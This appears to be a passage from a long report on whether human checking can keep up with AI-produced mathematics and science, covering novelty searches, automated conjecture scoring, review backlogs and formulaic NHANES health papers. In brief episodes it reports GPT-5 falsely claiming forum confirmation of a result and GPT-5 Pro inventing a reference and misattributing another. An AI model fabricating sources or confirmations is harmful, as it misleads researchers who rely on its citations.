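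A standard random argument shows that about n graphs are always enough. GPT-5 first answered that n were also necessary, and its answer included a false claim that somebody had confirmed this on an online forum. When the researchers challenged the answer, GPT-5 proved that at least n/2, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a construction that needs no more than that, which settled the question.

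They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When somebody separately asked GPT-5 Pro the question, it gave the answer and cited Alon's paper. An author who borrows an argument usually remembers reading it, so a referee can ask where it came from. A language model asked the same question may answer correctly, make up an answer or give none.

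### Why a failed search proves little

One published solution shows that a result isn't new, but no number of failed searches can prove that it is. Suppose that 70 of 100 problems already have a published solution, close to the share in the Aletheia study (9 of 13), and that a search finds such a solution 80% of the time. It would find 56 and miss 14, so 14 of the 44 problems for which it found nothing (32%) would already be solved.

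A second, independent search with the same success rate would reduce this to about 9%, but two people who search for the same words will miss the same papers.

Mathematicians check novelty in three main ways:

- They search the literature, by following chains of references or guessing which words an earlier author would have used.
- They ask experts, who may remember a remark or recognise a result as a special case of a known theorem. Few people can do this in any one area.
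- They look in registries of solved problems and libraries of formal proofs. A library like Mathlib can only reveal a precedent that somebody has formalised.

Registries are useful but incomplete. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) reports that Bloom's database contained 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026. It listed 576 as resolved and recorded Lean solutions for 318 problems, so at least 258 of the resolved problems had no recorded Lean solution.

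Problem sets made to test AI can also include problems that have already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) had to remove a problem in group theory because its answer was already in the literature. *Prove or Disprove. 100 Conjectures from the OEIS* lists conjectures based on an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with a warning that a few may already be in journals that are hard to access without a university subscription.

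AI search has made it much easier to find a precedent for a result. A mathematician can enter the statement of a problem instead of guessing the right phrase, and can run the search for hundreds of problems at once. Bubeck and colleagues found GPT-5's references generally accurate and easy to check. But GPT-5 Pro once gave Tim Gowers, who contributed to their paper, a reference to a paper that didn't exist. When he complained, it gave him a highly relevant one with the wrong authors.

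Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through literature search. Bloom, Terence Tao and others also post failed searches on the Erdős Problems site. Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. It is weaker evidence than a certificate that a number is prime, because it depends on how often searches miss existing solutions, which nobody has measured well.

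### Scoring novelty and interest automatically

People have tried to automate these judgments, partly because AI systems can propose conjectures as easily as proofs. Wong, Zeng and colleagues use two Lean commands in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2025). If `exact?` finds no library theorem that directly proves a statement, they take this as a sign that the statement is new, and if `aesop` can't prove it automatically, they take this as a sign that it isn't trivial.

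All 20 candidates from Wong and colleagues passed both tests, so the tests couldn't help choose between them. Most published theorems could also pass, because nobody has added them to the library. Every false statement would pass too, since Lean can't prove it. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is false because it allows zero, would count as new and non-trivial. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are only probes, and they also have a language model rate each candidate's novelty and possible significance.

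Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, measures how far a conjecture is from known ones. A language model turns each statement into a list of numbers, with similar statements getting similar lists, and the known conjectures form a cluster. A conjecture's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre, which is measured in units of the cluster's standard deviation in each direction. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 2 units from the centre scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second.

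This distance depends on how the model represents the text, which may have little to do with the mathematics. Problem 515 and the theorem that solved it use different words, so the distance between them could be large even though one follows from the other.

Das's system generated one conjecture that shows how much a check for interest can miss. It concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Let Q be a number that is divisible by 6 and has no repeated prime factor, and group the primes up to x by their remainder after division by Q. For each pair of remainders r and r + 2 where neither shares a prime factor with Q, take the size of the smaller group, and let B be the sum of these sizes. The conjecture is that there are at most B + 2 twin-prime pairs up to x.

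Das found no exception for Q = 30 or Q = 210 up to a million, and describes a full proof as beyond current methods. But the conjecture is false. Let Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and x = 100. There are eight pairs of twin primes up to 100:

(3, 5), (5, 7), (11, 13), (17, 19), (29, 31), (41, 43), (59, 61), (71, 73)

The first three pairs contain factors of Q, so B counts only the other five, and B + 2 is 7, which is less than 8. B leaves out more small primes as Q gets larger, and Das had tested only two small values of Q.

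Simple filters can at least remove the worst candidates. Das cites a project in which language models proposed 792 conjectures in group theory. Only about 420 were distinct, and a computer search found counterexamples to all but 40. A few of the conjectures were already in the literature. The same review cites LeanConjecturer, which generated over 12,000 statements and kept about 3,700 that were valid and that `aesop` couldn't prove. Someone would still have to read all 3,700 to find out whether any are interesting.

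### What a solved problem is worth

Feng and colleagues thought that none of Aletheia's four new answers deserved a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of student exercises. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, place three of the four at Level 0 and the fourth, problem 1051, at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where Level 2 means publishable. A generalisation of it that mathematicians developed with AI reached Level 2.

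These Erdos problems had been open for a long time mostly because few people had tried them. Tao makes this point in his list of AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures about number sequences, has a similar weakness. For 47% of its conjectures, the OEIS entry has no links or references, and one prolific mathematician proposed 37% of them.

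*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder set of 68 problems, which Bloom has since chosen from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two, with a budget of $300 per problem. Expert judgment in choosing problems therefore changes the result a great deal. But because Bloom selected for both interest and difficulty, the low score doesn't show that interesting problems are harder for AI.

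Tao argues that solving even good problems can do harm. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, he said that further optimising for problem-solving alone was "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", The Indian Express reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but aren't the destination. Mathematicians can learn more from failed attempts and partial results than from the final answer, and they may never make those attempts if a machine finds the answer first.

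In the 19th century, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem only for certain exponents, but the "ideal numbers" he used grew into a basic part of modern algebra. If a machine had given him a long, unreadable proof of the theorem, he would have had less reason to develop them.

Tao also worries about incentives. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that even a rumour of somebody working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript suggests this fear is realistic.

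Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, questions whether a theorem counts as proven if nobody can understand its proof. She told The Indian Express that a result's contribution includes the intuition it gives, the techniques behind it and the new perspectives it offers.

On the other side, mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they haven't understood. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. Later work showed that if a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the test is always right about a number n when run with every starting value up to 2(ln n)². A computer has now checked a proof of that hypothesis, so the guarantee holds whether or not anybody can follow the proof. It has limited practical use, since a 1,000-digit number would need about 10.6 million starting values and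 programmers are content with a few dozen random ones. But many other theorems also assume the hypothesis, and the proof makes them all unconditional at once.

Knowing that a conjecture is false is useful too, because people can stop trying to prove it. Both sides seem right about different benefits. A certified answer lets others build on the theorem, but they learn new methods only if somebody works out why it is true. Tao's objection is strongest for problems that mathematicians study mainly for the methods, and weakest for lemmas needed to finish something else.

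Some correct results are neither new nor important. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. A machine could prove that the square of any number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of any number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on. The identity (kn)² = k²n² proves all of these cases in one line. Yates wants journals to ask what a result adds to understanding, but also to leave room for work whose importance is still uncertain.

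### Predicting importance

A result's importance can take decades to become clear. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function from its totals along straight lines. In the 1960s the physicist Allan Cormack worked out how to reconstruct a cross-section of the body from X-rays, which is essentially the same problem, and only later learned of Radon's paper. CT scanners, which came into use in the 1970s, rely on this mathematics. A referee in 1917 could have confirmed that Radon's formula was correct without knowing that hospitals would use it.

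Experts can predict importance to some extent. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Articles that the journals rejected and that later appeared elsewhere generally received fewer citations than those they accepted. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to referees.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations and found no correlation among accepted papers. Reviewers may reject weak work more reliably than they rank good work.

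Early citations are also an unreliable guide. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that papers combining earlier research in unusual ways were more likely than others to become highly cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. Citations measure attention, which is only a proxy for importance, and scientists cite some papers to criticise them. None of these three studies focuses on pure mathematics, where a paper may take longer to be widely read.

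### Where use supplies a test

In applied fields, people can often measure whether a result is useful without deciding whether it is new or deep. The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google would save the company as much computing capacity if somebody had already published it. Evidence can also show that a treatment works before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

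Testing a result by using it still takes time and money. A drug needs a clinical trial, and testing a battery material means building a battery and charging it repeatedly. Sales and downloads are quicker to count, but they also depend on price, marketing and habit. Use is also a poor test of basic research, which can go unused for decades, as Radon's formula did.

Novelty still matters to an inventor who wants a patent, because patent offices reject inventions that somebody has already described in public. Examiners face the same difficulty as Bloom, since the earlier description may be in another language or use different words. A court can cancel a patent years later if a competitor finds a document that the examiner missed.

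## Where unchecked results would pile up first

When AI systems propose more results than people can check, scientists can either let the extra results wait or spend less time on each one and accept some that they shouldn't. A patent office faces the same choice when it receives more applications than its examiners can read.

A strict, slow check such as a clinical trial creates a growing backlog of results, while a quick, weak one lets false results through and may leave no backlog. Suppose journals receive 1,000 papers, 5% of which reach true conclusions, and hurried referees accept 90% of the true papers and 30% of the false ones. The journals would publish 45 true papers and 285 false ones, so 86% of the published papers would be wrong even though referees had read every submission.

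A strict check can also weaken under pressure, as human code review did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

### How a backlog grows

If A results arrive each month and specialists check C of them, the backlog B follows a simple rule:

new B = old B + A − C

If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, checking them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. The 40 hours are a guess. First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours on each short proof, and at that rate the total would be about five person-years. If specialists read only the 432 or so manuscripts without Lean code, at 40 hours each, the work would take about ten person-years.

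Suppose 20 specialists each spend 40 hours a month checking manuscripts. They would check 20 a month and finish the first 722 in about three years. If AI companies released another 722 every month, the backlog would grow by 702 a month, or by 682 with twice as many specialists.

Queues can become long even when checkers have enough time on average, because submissions arrive unevenly. In the simplest model, with one checker and random arrival and checking times, the average time from submission to verdict is 1/(C − A) years, where C is the number of papers the checker can handle per year and A is the number that arrive. If the checker can handle 100 papers a year, a verdict takes 18 days on average when 80 arrive, 73 days when 95 arrive, and a full year when 99 arrive.

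A backlog can also shrink without anybody checking the results in it. For example, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made it unnecessary to check OpenAI's weaker theorem about the zeta function. Many other results will never interest anyone, and an unchecked result does harm mainly when people rely on it.

### The fields compared

Drug trials are the most expensive check. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. By contrast, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce a paper on public health data in about two hours (*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*). The table gives rough figures for the main fields.

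| Field | Check | Typical time and cost | What the check misses | Producing a claim with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Kernels, and a person who reads the statement | Minutes to hours of computing, a few dollars | Wrong statements, faulty definitions | Days for a very long proof |
| Proofs in prose | Referees | One or two days' work for a short proof, half a year or more at a journal | Gaps that look like standard steps | About $12 for a short proof |
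| Software | Tests and code review | Minutes for tests, longer for review | Untested inputs, code that is hard to maintain | Minutes |
| Constructions and algorithms | Evaluator | Seconds to hours of computing | Faults in the evaluator | As little as a few dollars |
| Crystals | Synthesis and X-rays | Hours to weeks each | Disorder, compounds already known | Seconds |
| Designed proteins | Binding test | Days to weeks for many at once | Whether binding helps a patient | Computing time only |
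| Drugs | Clinical trials | Years, billions of dollars per approved drug | Rare side effects, other kinds of patient | Days for a list of hypotheses |
| Analyses of public health data | Journal peer review | Weeks to months of waiting, a few hours of referees' time | Chance findings, duplicates, hidden causes | About two hours |
| Economic policy | Natural experiments, later events | Years to decades | Other causes that changed at the same time | Minutes |

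AI can produce claims cheaply in every row, so the rows differ mainly in how long the check takes and how much it misses.

### Proofs, crystals and hypotheses

**Mathematics in prose** has a backlog of unchecked proofs that anyone can inspect, because OpenAI's manuscripts are in a public repository. This backlog is also the easiest to clear, since the AI systems that write prose proofs can increasingly write Lean versions too. Thang Luong, who led the work on Google DeepMind's Aletheia, still expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them (Google DeepMind).

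**Predicted crystals** already form a much larger backlog. GNoME alone predicted about 381,000 that are stable according to DFT calculations, far more than any laboratory can make. But chemists know these are only predictions and can pick out the few that look useful for a battery or a magnet. The harm would come from treating database entries as established facts, for instance when training another AI model on them.

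**Biomedical hypotheses** are harder to assess. An AI system can return several plausible drug targets in two days, and each may need months of laboratory work before a trial could begin. Testing is also getting more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues describe Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), which holds that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, or risen about 8% a year. Halving the cost by avoiding failed trials would undo about nine years of increases. A strict regulator stops most untested ideas from reaching patients as approved drugs, so the ideas accumulate before the trials.

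Some physics results are also hard to check. Researchers who want to test a theory at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, compete for time on a machine that took years to build.

### Analyses of public health data

Analyses of public datasets are the most likely place for unchecked results to pile up first, because claims are easy to produce, the usual check is weak, and researchers have measured results getting through it.

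The best-studied case is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Every two years it recruits about 10,000 people, interviews and examines them, and takes samples for laboratory tests. The 2021–2023 survey had more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data with a short program.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked for papers that linked a single factor in NHANES to a health condition. They found 341 in 147 journals:

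| Period | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, up to 9 October | 190 |

Such papers typically report that the link is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. A referee can check this one result but can't see how many other combinations people tried. Maupin and colleagues listed 217 factors and 162 outcomes for a later study of NHANES papers. If someone tested all 35,154 pairs and no factor had any effect, about 1,760 pairs would still look significant by chance, and each could become a paper.

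Suchak and colleagues tested how much this matters with 28 papers that each linked a factor or measurement to depression. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sets a stricter limit when people have run many tests. It works as follows:

1. List the 28 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Add 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, which gives 3.93.
3. For the p-value in position k, calculate the limit 0.05 × k / (28 × 3.93).
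4. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and keep it and all those before it.

The p-value in position 13 was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. The next two were both 0.008, above their limits of 0.0064 and 0.0068, and all the later ones were also above theirs. Only 13 of the 28 findings passed.

Some of the other 15 findings may be true, because a strict correction also removes some true ones. But the figure of 28 includes only published tests. If the teams had tried many others, the correction should be stricter. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how many hypotheses to count.

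They also found signs that authors had chosen the data to fit the result. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years available. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although the survey had relevant data for 1999–2020.

Maupin and colleagues searched for papers that tested the same factor against the same outcome in NHANES. They found 411 papers covering only 156 factor-outcome pairs. Six papers in one year linked a score for antioxidants in diet and lifestyle to chronic kidney disease. The number of duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using NHANES roughly doubled.

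To see whether AI could produce such duplicates, Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite published papers with slightly different numbers. Standard plagiarism software gave all three rewritten papers scores that would normally raise no alarm. The researchers didn't submit the papers to journals, so the experiment doesn't show that referees would have accepted them, though editors had already accepted the 411 real duplicates.

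Bad papers can also be cited more than a good one that contradicts them. Three NHANES papers reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. The three simple papers had 30 citations in total, and the careful one had two.

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search beyond NHANES to 36 health datasets. They used 2014–2022 data to project the number of papers from each dataset, then compared this with the actual number. Nine datasets were well above trend. Together these had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than projected.

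Titles also became more alike. In 2022, 20% of papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of deaths and diseases, had the word "trends" in their titles. In 2025, 69% did. Spick and colleagues used papers mentioning genomics for comparison. The number of those papers grew only 1.4-fold over the same period, and their titles hardly changed.

These figures count papers above a trend line, not false results, and some of the extra papers will be sound. Researchers may also have found the datasets useful for reasons unrelated to AI. Spick and colleagues infer the role of AI from the timing and the repetitive titles. The excess is still large enough to affect medical evidence. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns that systematic reviewers will now collect these papers because they have passed peer review and appear in indexed journals.

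Byrne and Stender (2025) report in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the processes at some journals. Careful papers presumably wait longer as a result.

### Backlogs that nobody counts

People can count OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts, GNoME's untested crystals and the drugs in registered trials, so they can see when one of these backlogs grows and decide whether to spend more on checking.

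Nobody counts the AI-suggested hypotheses that never leave a laboratory's chat logs, or the statistical tests that researchers run but don't report, although readers need the number of unreported tests to interpret the published ones. Published papers are easy to count, but no database records how many have been checked beyond peer review. The surge in NHANES papers began in 2022, and Suchak and colleagues measured it only three years later, after reading the papers one by one.

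Fields that don't count their unchecked results could be worse off than mathematics while appearing to have no problem. Economics may be one of them, since AI can write many policy papers and an error in how a paper compares places may never be found.

### Forecasts of a bottleneck

Several groups expect checking to limit how much AI can speed up science, but they disagree about what is scarce.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* emphasises laboratories. According to the paper, AI agents make ideas abundant while tests remain slow and costly, and this gap is widening in most disciplines. The evidence is mainly interviews with ten DeepMind researchers and engineers, who know the systems well but work for the company that sells them.

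*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource. Its model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the output, which depends on people's time and experience. If both are low, firms can safely automate the task. If automating is cheap but verifying is too expensive, firms still have a reason to use the unverified output, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Output then grows quickly, but only the part that people can verify has reliable value.

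The NHANES papers fit this description well. An author can publish one after a few hours' work, while readers and patients suffer the consequences if the finding is wrong.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that fewer people may be able to check results in the future. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so a firm that automates the routine work trains fewer experts. "If we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk," Catalini told MIT Sloan (Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*).

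When applied to science, the model's weakest assumption is that verification always takes human time. A Lean kernel can check a million-line proof without anyone reading it, although someone still has to read the theorem statement and its definitions. The model therefore describes medicine and data analysis better than mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that science was already producing too many papers. The number published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they cite several signs that progress has been constant or slowing. For example, physicists, chemists and doctors rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s as about as important as those from the 1910s, despite far more funding and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to speed up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

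They think this happens because each scientist can read only so many papers. When thousands arrive, readers turn to work that is already famous, and unusual ideas get lost. Careers also depend on publication counts, which reward safe projects.

The measures of progress are all indirect, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. AlphaFold scores as not disruptive on one that is based on citation patterns. Overproduction is also only one possible cause of a slowdown. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) suggests that scientists have already found the simple theories and that the remaining problems are more complex. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because new fields keep opening up easy questions. Both explanations could be partly true, and it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown each accounts for.

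### Weak links

Economists argue more generally that the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose a research project takes nine months, three for ideas and analysis and six for experiments. If AI cut the three months to nothing, the project would still take six months, so a team could finish at most 50% more projects a year.

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a similar model of the whole economy by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In that model, automation eventually accelerates growth, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40. Jones also estimates that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. This matches the research example, because 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

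Others expect much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues, who quote him, note that heads of AI companies may be biased because optimistic forecasts help them raise money. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, leaves AI-driven science out of his ten-year growth forecast because he thinks large effects are unlikely so soon.

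The weak-link argument is strongest against AI that only produces more candidates. A laboratory that can run 100 tests a year finds 100 × p × s true results, where p is the base rate and s is the share of true candidates that the test accepts. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.9, it finds 4.5 a year, and ten times as many untested ideas wouldn't change that. But if AI raises p to 0.2, the same laboratory finds 18. So Amodei's forecast depends partly on whether AI makes better guesses. Hit rates in protein design have improved in this way, but phase 2 trials of AI-designed drugs haven't clearly shown such an improvement yet.

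### The case that checking will keep up

The best evidence against a lasting bottleneck comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of a theorem that people had been working to formalise since 2024. Volunteers then certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day of its release. In both cases, software that people had built in advance made checking faster.

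People still need to understand and reuse these proofs, which takes longer. Anthropic's technical report describes most of the Fermat code as machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept (Anthropic). According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the Riemann proof came from AI and said that no human yet fully understands it.

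Formal proof won't help as much elsewhere. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that even quantum mechanics and gravity are inconsistent with each other. Their system AI-Descartes is a partial exception. It proposes formulas that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover to check them against known theory, but it only works for problems in the physical sciences where researchers can write down the theory.

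Checks that don't rely on formal proof, such as laboratory tests, can also become cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

**AI reviewers.** *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI found 21% of the errors in manuscripts. Newer models probably do better, but they could still cause trouble by missing the same errors as each other. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of false papers. A second reviewer that also misses 10%, independently of the first, would reduce this to 1%. If the second is instead a similar model that misses 80% of the papers the first one missed, 8% still get through.

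A journal can run a good checker on every submission, even though authors can keep using cheap, unreliable models after good ones exist. Ma doubts that better AI can solve the problem, partly because of that continued use. For a paper on NHANES, an AI system could download the same data, repeat the analysis with all available years, and search for earlier papers on the same question, all without a new experiment.

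The bottleneck forecast is therefore weakest in the fields with the strongest evidence of bad papers. Formulaic NHANES papers got through mainly because few journals ran checks that would have taken little effort. Maupin and colleagues blame strong incentives to publish often, which are cultural for authors and financial for journals. Easier AI checking won't change those incentives by itself. In drug development, by contrast, companies and regulators have strong reasons to run the check, but it takes years.

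### Proposed remedies

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies to decide which results to check first. In a prediction market on a scientific claim, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the claim holds up in a later test. A price of 30 cents means that traders collectively put the chance of that at roughly 30%.

In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues used a prediction market to forecast whether psychology studies would replicate, and it correctly predicted 71% of 41 replications. The forecasts were useful but far from certain, and the traders were researchers who understood the field.

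Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are true and a laboratory can test only 100. A random selection would include five true ones on average. If a market or an AI ranking puts 40% of the true ones in the top 100, the laboratory tests 20 of them, four times as many for the same money. The other 30 go untested, and they may include the most unusual ideas because traders tend to back familiar ones. Laboratories should test a few low-ranked candidates at random to find out what the ranking misses. Markets can't replace checking, because traders can't be paid until somebody tests the claim.

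*The Verification Bottleneck* also proposes "verification cascades", which label each claim by how thoroughly people have checked it. If journals and search engines displayed these labels, they would help readers tell a peer-reviewed claim from a replicated one.

The blueprints that Ma proposes are claim graphs, which would show referees which evidence supports each claim. They would help most with long arguments, whose structure takes a lot of work to rebuild. A formulaic NHANES paper has almost no structure to rebuild. Its referee needs to know how many other tests the authors ran, and a blueprint would show this only if they chose to report it. An AI system can also generate a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose.

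A shared registry of every pair of factor and outcome tested in a public dataset would address that gap. An editor could look up a pair and see, for example, that five papers had already covered it. Of Maupin and colleagues' 411 duplicates, 255 repeated a pair that another paper in the set already covered. The registry would also show how many tests had been run, which researchers need to know to correct for multiple comparisons. Geneticists once had a similar flood of unreliable findings and responded with registered study plans, reporting standards and a much stricter significance threshold, usually 0.00000005.

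NHANES data are already public, so an author can find a significant result first and register the "plan" afterwards. Three of the nine datasets in Spick and colleagues' list require an application before anyone sees the data, but they still attracted many more papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers rose 2.3-fold for the UK Biobank, 2.9-fold for a Chinese survey of older people and 5.5-fold for FinnGen, a Finnish genetic study. However, the restrictions on the UK Biobank and FinnGen cover only part of the data, because some of their genetic results are open to everyone.

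NHANES recruits new participants for each survey, so a better check is to look for a link in the older surveys and test it once in the newest one. Of the 1,760 false links that would appear by chance, only about 44 (2.5%) would be significant again in the same direction. This check wouldn't catch a link like the one between vitamin D and depression, because a hidden cause such as poor diet would be present in both sets of data.

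*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have announced that they will no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. This will stop many bad papers and some good ones. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such rules divert papers to other journals. The *Journal of Global Health* instead asks authors to explain five aspects of their analysis, but *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can write those explanations too.

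Closing the datasets would be worse than leaving them open. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, explain that open data are used to mass-produce papers but also let other scientists catch fraud. If NHANES were not public, Suchak and colleagues could not have compared the years of data each paper used with the years available.

Rules about papers will not replace experiments on crystals and biomedical hypotheses, so these fields need more laboratories. Google DeepMind recommends that governments open public facilities to researchers who need to test AI predictions, and that they fund shared automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose using markets to allocate scarce tests between AI agents and human scientists. A market can direct tests to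 whoever values them most, but research on diseases of poor people would then need public money to compete.

### Signs to watch

The forecasts make different predictions about quantities that people can measure:

| Measure | Latest figure | If checking keeps up | If checking is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-written mathematics papers whose main theorem has a Lean proof | About 35% of OpenAI's October 2026 release | Rises towards 100% | Stays low as releases grow |
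| Papers above trend in the nine health datasets | 11,577 in 2025 | Falls, with no surge elsewhere | Rises or moves to other datasets |
| Published NHANES findings that survive correction | 13 of 28 on depression | Rises | Stays near half or falls |
| Share of errors in papers that AI reviewers find | 21% | Rises, with few false alarms | Rises only with many false alarms |
| Predicted crystals that form as predicted, out of those tested | 8 of 34 | Rises on new targets | Stays the same while predictions multiply |
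| Cost of developing a new drug | About $2.6 billion, on a rising trend | Falls | Keeps rising |

Spick and colleagues have published their code, so anybody can repeat their count of dataset papers each year. If the number of papers based on NHANES falls but the number based on other surveys surges, the publishers' rules have only moved the problem. Changes in the cost of developing drugs will take much longer to appear, because most drugs that AI systems propose in 2026 will finish their trials in the 2030s.
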